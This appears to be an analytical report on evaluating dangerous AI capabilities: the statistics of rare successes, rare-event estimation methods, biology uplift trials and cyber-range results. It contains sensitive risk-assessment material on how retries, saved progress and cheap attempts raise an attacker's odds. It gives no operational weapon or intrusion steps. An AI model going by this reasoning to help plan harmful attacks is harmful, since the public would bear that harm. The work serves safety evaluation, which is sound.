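If a system fails all 20 independent tests, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 13.9%. A system with that success rate would succeed at least once in 30 independent attempts with probability $1-(1-0.139)^{30}$, or about 99%. Twenty straight failures therefore don't rule out that someone who can try 30 times would almost certainly succeed.

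Substituting $p_{\max}$ into the formula for repeated attempts gives a simple rule. After n failed tests, the highest chance that k attempts include a success is

$$1-0.05^{k/n}$$

If every test fails and the actor can make as many attempts as the evaluator ran tests, the upper limit on the actor's chance of succeeding at least once is 95%. For an actor with 30 attempts, the evaluator would need 853 failures in a row to lower that limit to 10%, and nearly 9,000 to lower it to 1%. These limits are worst cases rather than best guesses. A system that failed 20 times may well be unable to do the task at all, but 20 failures are not enough to establish that.

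Khurdi's study shows how easily a small number of runs can miss an uncommon event. It concerns accidental damage instead of deliberate harm, but the statistics are the same. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and no model caused damage in every run of any task. Among 13 model-task pairs that produced damage during the design phase, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. For the models kept out of that phase, the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from only five pairs, and Khurdi had set eight in advance as the minimum for a firm result.

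Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of its 32 runs on one task. At that rate, an auditor has an 84% chance of seeing no damage in a single run, and still a better than even chance of seeing none in four. The auditor needs about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The 95% interval for the rate extends down to 5.3%, and at that rate the auditor would need about 55 runs.

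Khurdi built the tasks to produce damage often enough to study, so the results do not show how common such damage is in ordinary use. They also do not rule out that agents sometimes fail a task every time, because the exact upper limit for zero out of five pairs is 45%. The rule of three would give 60%, so evaluators should use the exact formula for very small samples.

### Estimating a success rate too low to observe

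If the true success rate is one in a million, an evaluator would need about a million full runs to see one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three ways to avoid needing so many runs in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*.

**The probability of a known solution.** A language model writes by choosing one short piece of text, or token, after another, and it assigns a probability to each possible choice. The evaluator takes a solution that a person has written and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens:

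$$P(\text{solution}) = \prod_{j} P(x_j \mid \text{everything before } x_j)$$

Multiplying the probabilities a model assigns to each token of a particular solution gives the chance that the model would produce that solution word for word. The true success rate must be at least as high, but it can be much higher because a task usually has many solutions and each solution can be worded in many ways. If a solution has 500 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 90%, the product is about one in $10^{23}$, even if the model solves the task every time in its own words.

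**Multiplying success over milestones.** The evaluator divides the task into stages that the agent has to complete in order, and starts the agent at each stage as if it had already finished the previous ones. The estimate is the product of the success rates:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the task 1% of the time. In 100 full runs, the evaluator expects one success and has a 37% chance of seeing none. In 100 runs of each milestone, the evaluator expects ten successes at each, and the standard error of the estimated completion rate falls from 1 percentage point to about 0.4. This takes little extra work if each milestone is half the task.

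**Expert best-of-N.** At every step, the evaluator samples N possible continuations from the model and sorts them from most to least probable. An expert reads down the list and chooses the first that would make progress. If the expert chooses number i, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so a choice further down the list counts as more help:

$$P(\text{task}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

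The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. It cannot exceed 1/2, however easy the step is, so the estimate for a task of ten trivial steps is at most 1 in 1,024.

### How the milestone and expert estimates performed

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the milestone and expert methods against actual success rates. In their ten tasks, mostly adapted from GAIA, an agent ran programs and solved logic and maths problems. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo attempted some easier ones. They ran the agent 100 times on each task from start to finish and 100 times on each milestone.

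The milestone method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the expected order. The actual success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When any run with the right final answer counted as a success, the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low because agents had reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out.

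The expert method did worse. Its estimates had little relation to the actual success rates and were too low throughout, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to the factor of at most 1/2 per step.

Both methods underestimate success, which makes a dangerous system look safe. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a strict sequence of steps, which suits the milestone method, and they expect larger errors on open-ended work. This suggests that milestones could still be useful when a harmful procedure has only one workable order of steps, because the method then leaves out few routes to success. However, with 100 full runs per task, Højmark and colleagues could not check estimates far below 1%, and those are the cases for which evaluators need such methods.

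### What ten failures at every milestone can prove

Phuong and colleagues ran two early Gemini models on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues estimated the chance of success in one complete attempt at below 1 in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what the same forty failures imply about an actor who keeps trying.

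The answer depends on what a failure destroys. Suppose the agent passes each of k milestones with a small probability p and makes B attempts, where each attempt covers one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly

$$B\,p^{k}$$

If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs k successes in any positions, and its chance is roughly

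$$\frac{(Bp)^{k}}{k!}$$

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent can make while its chance of finishing stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If failures erase all progress, the number is at least 169 by a direct proof and 185 by a computer-assisted one. If the agent keeps its progress, the number is only 10.

At that confidence level, the forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at all four milestones. The next table uses their model to show the highest chance of finishing that is consistent with the record for different numbers of attempts.

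| Attempts at single milestones | Every failure erases all progress | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | less than 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 30 | less than 0.2% | 27% |
| 100 | less than 0.6% | 98% |

A record of complete failure is therefore quite reassuring when any mistake ruins the only sample and the actor must start again, but it gives almost no reassurance when someone can save their work after each stage and make 100 attempts. An evaluator who reports such a record should state which situation the harm resembles.

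The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of success in real use is never higher than it was from the prepared starting points, whatever happened earlier in the effort. The forty runs cannot test this assumption, which would fail if the agent learned from its mistakes or if some shared cause made all attempts succeed together. The calculation also assumes that no other route to the goal exists, an assumption that failed for the milestone method in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

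### Newer methods for rare events

Højmark and colleagues recommended using rare-event statistics and suggested *weighted ensemble sampling*, a technique from physical simulation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The evaluator starts many responses at once, gives them equal weight and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, the evaluator uses a signal from inside the model to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to produce the rare event. The evaluator then copies responses in the promising groups that have few responses, drops some from the crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

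Suppose 4 of 100 unfinished responses look promising, so together they carry a weight of 0.04. The evaluator turns them into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0008 each and lets them finish. If five of the copies reach the event and no other response does, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average whichever signal is used to sort the responses, although a poor signal makes it noisier. Unlike milestones, this method allows for unexpected routes, because every response comes from the original model and only the final result counts.

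*Importance sampling* deliberately changes the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a copy of the model until it produces the rare event often, then multiplies each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. Expert best-of-N uses an arbitrary factor in place of this correct ratio.

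Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for events between one in ten million and one in a billion, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events below one in ten million were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That error would be too large for a success rate near 50%, but it is small enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in a thousand.

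*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers a similar range of probabilities, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, much as milestones do, but sets the levels from a running score instead of fixing them in advance. It also introduces a way to grade such estimates against known probabilities.

These methods are more principled than those of 2024, but nobody should yet rely on them to rule out a dangerous capability. Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the events they studied were features of generated text. Some of the methods also need access to a model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack. To use weighted ensemble sampling on an agent doing a long task, the evaluator would have to copy the whole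 state of the task at every pause. That is feasible for a virtual computer, but not for a half-finished laboratory sample.

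## Measuring biological capability by fatal errors and by trials with novices

Biological work is a leading case of precision dependence, partly because nobody can save a copy of a half-finished laboratory sample and return to it after a mistake. A procedure can take weeks and dozens of steps, and feedback often comes late. If a sample becomes contaminated on the second day, the worker may not find out until it fails on the ninth. Some of the skill is also *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising and find it hard to write down. A novice with excellent written instructions may miss signs of unhealthy cells that an experienced worker can see.

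Evaluators measure biological capability with written questions, fault-finding exercises, plans that experts score, and physical trials. A new model can answer a set of written questions within hours, while a physical trial takes months. Evaluators therefore have much more evidence about what models know than about what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

### Written questions and fault-finding

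The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions with images, on which experts average 22%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview and 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, gives a score of 58%. The test no longer ranks the strongest models reliably. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

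A high score shows that a model has specialised knowledge, including some that few textbooks cover. It is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a long procedure, because each question stands alone and a wrong answer loses only one mark. The score also isn't a success rate per step. Experts who average 22% still complete laboratory work, since they can look things up, ask colleagues and repeat a failed step.

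Written tests also assume that someone asks the right question. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write these questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues, of Scale AI and SecureBio, found in February 2026 that novices with AI help were about four times as accurate on written biology tests as novices without it. The novices with AI help beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but they did worse than the models did alone, so even on written tests they did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

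By early 2025, models were scoring near the maximum on several such tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explained at the time that a model that reaches the maximum score is not necessarily dangerous, but that its developers then need another way to show it is safe.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to laboratory work. The evaluator describes a procedure that went wrong, and the model has to explain why or suggest a fix. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That figure is relative, so if experts solved 40% of the problems, a model that was 90% better would solve 76% and still miss about one in four. On ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, below an expert baseline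 of 54%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests and the experts differ.

Fault-finding matters a great deal for precision because repairing errors makes a long procedure much more likely to succeed. But in these exercises, the evaluator has already noticed that something went wrong and described it. In a real laboratory, the worker has to notice the fault in time to fix it and report the right details to the model, and a novice may fail to do either.

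### Counting fatal errors in written plans

Plans scored by experts test whether a person and a model can put together a whole procedure on paper. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for a difficult published procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 *critical-failure gates*, and an error at any of them would guarantee that the procedure failed.

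Six biologists had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times as an agent, without a human partner. For comparison, Anthropic included an earlier trial in which ten people used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, which is 10% of the gates.

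| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Mean critical failures (of 18) | Implied chance of no critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 | 1% |
| Level that Anthropic considers notable | | 1.8 | 15% |

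The last column is a rough calculation rather than a result from the trial. It assumes that all 18 gates are equally hard and that errors at different gates are independent. If m is the mean number of critical failures, then

$$P(\text{no critical failure}) = \left(1-\frac{m}{18}\right)^{18}$$

Reducing the mean number of fatal errors per protocol from 4.3 to 1.8 would remove less than three-fifths of the errors, but it would make a flawless protocol about 20 times as likely. A modest drop in the mean can therefore represent a large increase in danger.

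In the actual trial, nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Twelve failures in twelve attempts would, by themselves, be compatible with a success rate as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The error counts are more informative because they show that most protocols needed several corrections to work.

A mean does not show whether people made different errors or all made the same four. If they all made the same four, the chance of a flawless protocol with this model would be close to zero, but a later model that got those four points right could raise it suddenly. Publishing the failure rate at each gate would give much better warning of such a jump.

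How much the count matters also depends on who reads the protocol. If a skilled colleague would notice and correct four in five of the fatal errors, the same calculation gives a 41% chance that none remains, instead of 0.7%. Four critical failures are a serious obstacle for someone who follows the text exactly, but a much smaller one for a team that can check it. However, Anthropic emphasises that a large gap remains between a perfect protocol and a successful procedure, which is difficult even for experts.

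Comparisons between the models are weak. People using Opus 4.6 made more fatal errors than those using the older Opus 4.5, but this may reflect chance or different conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days and the other groups over three. The comparison with the control group, which used the internet, is firmer. Anthropic reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's, although the text of its report gives no mean for that group. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial set of notes, gives a mean of 11.6 critical failures. The notes also give 6.5 instead of 6.6 for Opus 4.6, so their author may have read both numbers off a chart.

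The agent did about as well alone as the biologists did with its help. Its five protocols had three to five critical failures each and ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols. Five protocols are only suggestive evidence, but the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people who use a model can fail to benefit from all of its ability.

Mythos Preview looked more dangerous in automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, each with a notable level of 0.80, but was far from the notable level on critical failures. If an evaluator reported only one kind of result, readers' view of the danger would depend heavily on which one it was.

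Anthropic plans to retire another automated test because of doubts about the grader. In this test, a design has to meet five criteria at once. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one target in ten, although it got the highest possible result on two of them. Anthropic warns that the grader may reject some valid designs and accept some that would not work, so the test is a poor guide to real success.

### Ratings and comparisons by experts

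Anthropic also asks specialists to develop a dangerous scenario with the model. They then rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide), and feasibility from 0 to 3. More than a dozen experts took part for Mythos Preview. The median uplift rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model can help people make known weapons. For novel weapons, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three.

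The biology experts' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was again 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Of three chemistry experts, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it a 0. A panel of three can't give a stable average when one rater disagrees that strongly.

The written comments are more useful for judging precision. Experts found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and quantities the model had guessed. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. This supports the concern that novices adopt a model's mistakes. It also means that the experts' high feasibility ratings partly reflect their own ability to catch errors.

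A defensive exercise tested whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. The biologists on two teams specialized in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

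The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing small technical problems, including a trade-off that the model had not mentioned. This made little difference to the score for a written plan, but it could determine whether a procedure succeeds when one such problem is enough to ruin the result. The near-tie therefore does not show that generalists would do as well as specialists in a laboratory.

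Other trials have looked for a single dangerous plan instead of measuring average performance. Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to construct a catastrophic scenario, and would have considered the result notable if even one plan was both credible and substantially improved by the model. External graders found no such plan. But ten participants are too few to reliably find a rare success. If one person in 20 could produce such a plan, all ten would fail about 60% of the time.

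*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on subjective ratings from what may be fewer than ten experts, without a third-party check. This criticism is fair, and it applies to both reassuring and alarming ratings. Anthropic's list of evaluations for Mythos 5.1 also includes no critical-failure trial, so readers cannot tell whether the number of critical failures has fallen since April. Anthropic has since published a system card with *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

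Few other developers have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

The list seems to leave out a trial that OpenAI ran on GPT-4 in 2024, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, while the other half also had the model. Access to the model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. The biologists may have benefited more than the students. However, the scale gives partial credit, so even a clear increase in the average would not have shown whether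 any of the plans would work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest test of whether AI helps novices do the physical work took place from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. They were then randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

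Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks. The tasks used harmless materials but together imitated a more dangerous workflow. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that the main outcome would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

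Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. However, the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, the routine work of keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also finished about six days sooner.

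The difference in cell culture was not statistically significant across all participants, but it was among the 128 who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). This is the trial's best evidence that AI helped, but it is one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing more than one task.

After seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. The model estimates that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, the estimate is more useful as a starting point for the next trial than as a confirmed result.

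Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because a person can reach a late step only by passing the earlier ones. More people in the AI group also started the tasks, so an early advantage can reappear at every later step. Still, the results suggest that models helped people get started and make progress, which a pass-or-fail score would have missed.

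Tacit skill does not fully explain why so few people finished. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can demonstrate physical technique. The models often gave wrong answers on a different core task, which required exact choices of genetic material and supplies. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

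Better answers from newer models could quickly remove errors in choosing materials, while clumsy technique may improve more slowly. Some of the obstacles that limited novices in 2025 may therefore have been temporary.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a few individuals could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's 6.6%.

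Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish. They planned the trial to detect an increase in completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a survey of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

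The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI help cutting completions to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half, so the trial is weak evidence either way. A trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A longer trial might also help, because more people in both groups would finish.

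The completion rate does not measure precision in the strict sense either. Participants had unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, so the trial resembled pass@k more than a single attempt with a scarce sample. They also did not have to carry their own product from one core task to the next, so a hidden flaw in one task could not ruin another. Both features, along with the fully equipped laboratory that the researchers provided, made the work easier than a continuous procedure with a single sample.

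Other features of the trial may have made AI help look less useful than it could be. Participants could work only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A more determined or better-trained user might have got more from the same models, although heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk, which seems right, particularly because the models are now more than a year old.

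### How gains on single steps could compound

If steps are independent, gains on each one multiply. Suppose AI help raises a novice's chance of success from 50% to 70% on each of five steps. The chance of completing all five then rises from about 3% ($0.5^5$) to about 17% ($0.7^5$), so a 1.4-fold gain on each step becomes a 5.4-fold gain overall.

This calculation is a reason not to dismiss an estimate of 1.42 per task as small. But the steps are probably not independent, because a careful person is likely to do better than a careless one on most of them. In the extreme case, the same people succeed at every step.

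| How the five steps are related | Completion at 50% per step | Completion at 70% per step | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 17% | 5.4-fold |
| The same people succeed at every step | 50% | 70% | 1.4-fold |

Differences in skill therefore raise the number of people who finish but reduce how much the gains compound. Hong and colleagues allowed for this when planning their trial. Multiplying their assumed success rates for the three core tasks would have given completion rates of 13% without AI and 31% with it. They instead assumed that success at two of the tasks was correlated, which raised the rates to 18.8% and 40.4% and lowered the expected gain from 2.4-fold to 2.1-fold.

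Their results also show little sign that gains compound across tasks. If a 1.42-fold gain multiplied across three tasks, the overall gain would be about 2.9-fold, but the same Bayesian model estimates only a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The interval is wide, and AI help may have been less useful on the core tasks than on a typical one, so this result does not rule out compounding. Still, it is a reason not to multiply the per-task estimate and present the product as a finding.

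The completion rate may also stay low if a model helps participants with every step except the hardest. An evaluator can look for such a bottleneck by recording where each attempt ends and by starting some participants partway through the procedure, as in the milestone method.

### Evidence on newer models

The AI Security Institute's report contains more worrying evidence about novices. It appeared in December 2025 and drew on two years of government testing, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In late 2024, the institute first saw models write protocols that it judged accurate, and it has since confirmed that such protocols are feasible in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible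 protocol for one difficult procedure.

A laboratory check clearly improves on scoring by experts alone, because it can reveal an error that every grader missed. But a fivefold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, which imply very different levels of danger. Someone who writes a feasible protocol may also be unable to carry it out. If trained staff did the physical work, their skill may have made up for gaps in the protocol.

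According to Transformer, the institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. This does not by itself show uplift, since five of Hong and colleagues' novices completed the core tasks with only the internet. To measure uplift, an evaluator has to know how many people in each group tried and how many succeeded.

No comparable randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. In its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the 2025 trial, recommends repeating such studies regularly because both the models and people's skill in using them will change. It compares written tests to a driver's manual, which someone can memorise without being able to drive.

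Regular trials would still lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and two months later Anthropic reported on a stronger model. Counting fatal errors is much quicker to repeat, but nobody has shown how well the count predicts success in a laboratory. Evaluators could test this by having novices write protocols for a harmless procedure, counting the fatal errors, and having the same novices carry the protocols out. If novices with fewer fatal errors produced many more usable samples, the count could serve as an early warning between trials. If they didn't, a fall in the count from 4.3 to 1.8 would be much less alarming than it seems.

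## Measuring cyber capability when attacks can be retried

Computer attacks are usually much easier to retry than laboratory work. A model that succeeds three times in ten may therefore be of little use for a delicate biological procedure but still be dangerous when used for computer attacks.

### Why many cyber tasks tolerate failure

Attempts at cyber tasks are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

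Attackers can also often tell immediately whether an attempt worked, for example by whether a protected file opens. An agent can use the same feedback to correct itself during a run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, larger computing budgets help most where agents can check their own work, as in cyber, coding and maths. On a healthcare benchmark, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

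A larger token budget allows either one long run, in which the agent has time to undo its mistakes, or several short ones. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would be enough for 25 runs of 2 million each, and if these were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But short runs don't help with a task that takes more tokens than each run allows. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

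Irregular, a company that tests the offensive security skills of AI models, measures *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If 30% of those runs succeeded, each success would cost about $283. The same run costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, so it would reach the same cost per success if only one run in 238 succeeded. AISI usually does ten test runs, which is far too few to detect a success rate that low.

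Cost per success usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises again. AISI explains that beyond some point, extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or is pursuing an approach that won't work. Some mistakes therefore ruin a run even in forgiving cyber tasks, but the attacker can start another.

A failed attempt can make the next one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used progress a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. The formula for independent attempts would then understate the attacker's chances. An evaluator who resets the network after every run can't observe this effect.

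### Cyber work that needs precision

An intruder who wants to read an organisation's messages for months has to stay unnoticed throughout. A single alarm can end the operation, even if every technical step has worked. Previously unknown software flaws are also scarce, because defenders can repair a flaw once they have seen someone use it.

Attackers may not be able to retry an attack on industrial equipment, however. Someone who interferes with a power station or a water plant is acting on a physical process, which nobody can restore from a saved copy, and a wrong command might trigger an automatic shutdown or alert an operator.

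To measure precision in such work, an evaluator would count a run as successful only if the agent reached the goal without setting off an alarm or making an irreversible mistake. Most published cyber results show only whether the agent reached the goal.

### How a simulated network measures an attack

AISI's early cyber tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent exploits a weakness in a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these tasks were unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems, and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore began to build *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks of computers, services and deliberate vulnerabilities. The agent starts with access to the network and has to work through a chain of vulnerabilities in order.

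The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI records how many steps the agent has completed as it uses them, and usually averages the results over ten runs. The average number of steps gives partial credit for unfinished runs, while the share of complete runs counts only those in which the agent finishes all 32 steps within the limit.

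The token budget strongly affects both. AISI found that no model completed this range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete runs.

The agent can also retry within a single run, because the range doesn't penalize failed attempts. A model that completes 30% of its runs may have made hundreds of mistakes and recovered from them, so its completion rate doesn't show that it can get 32 steps right the first time.

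### Results on the 32-step range

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

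More recently, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the range in one run out of ten. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the two best results were 6 and 7 runs out of 10. The most capable U.S. models averaged 28.5 steps.

The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each completion rate, calculated with the exact formula for small samples.

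| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best result in CAISI's report | | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

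The average number of steps can hide how close a model is to finishing. The three complete runs by the first version of Mythos Preview account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got. The main difference between the two models was that Mythos Preview sometimes got past the middle of the chain and then finished it.

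This suggests that a few hard steps block many runs. If so, a small improvement at those steps could sharply increase the number of complete runs. But AISI points out that when a run stalls, the step count doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain such a long task.

### How much ten runs can establish

The intervals for 3 and 6 complete runs out of 10 overlap widely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and completed nine of their twenty runs between them, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. These runs alone are therefore weak evidence that the later version was better. The later version also completed a second range that the first version had failed to complete, which makes a real improvement more likely.

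The uncertainty matters less if the attacker can retry. The next table compares an attacker who needs at least one success in five attempts with one who needs all five to succeed, assuming the attempts are independent.

| True success rate per run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 65% | 99.5% | 12% |

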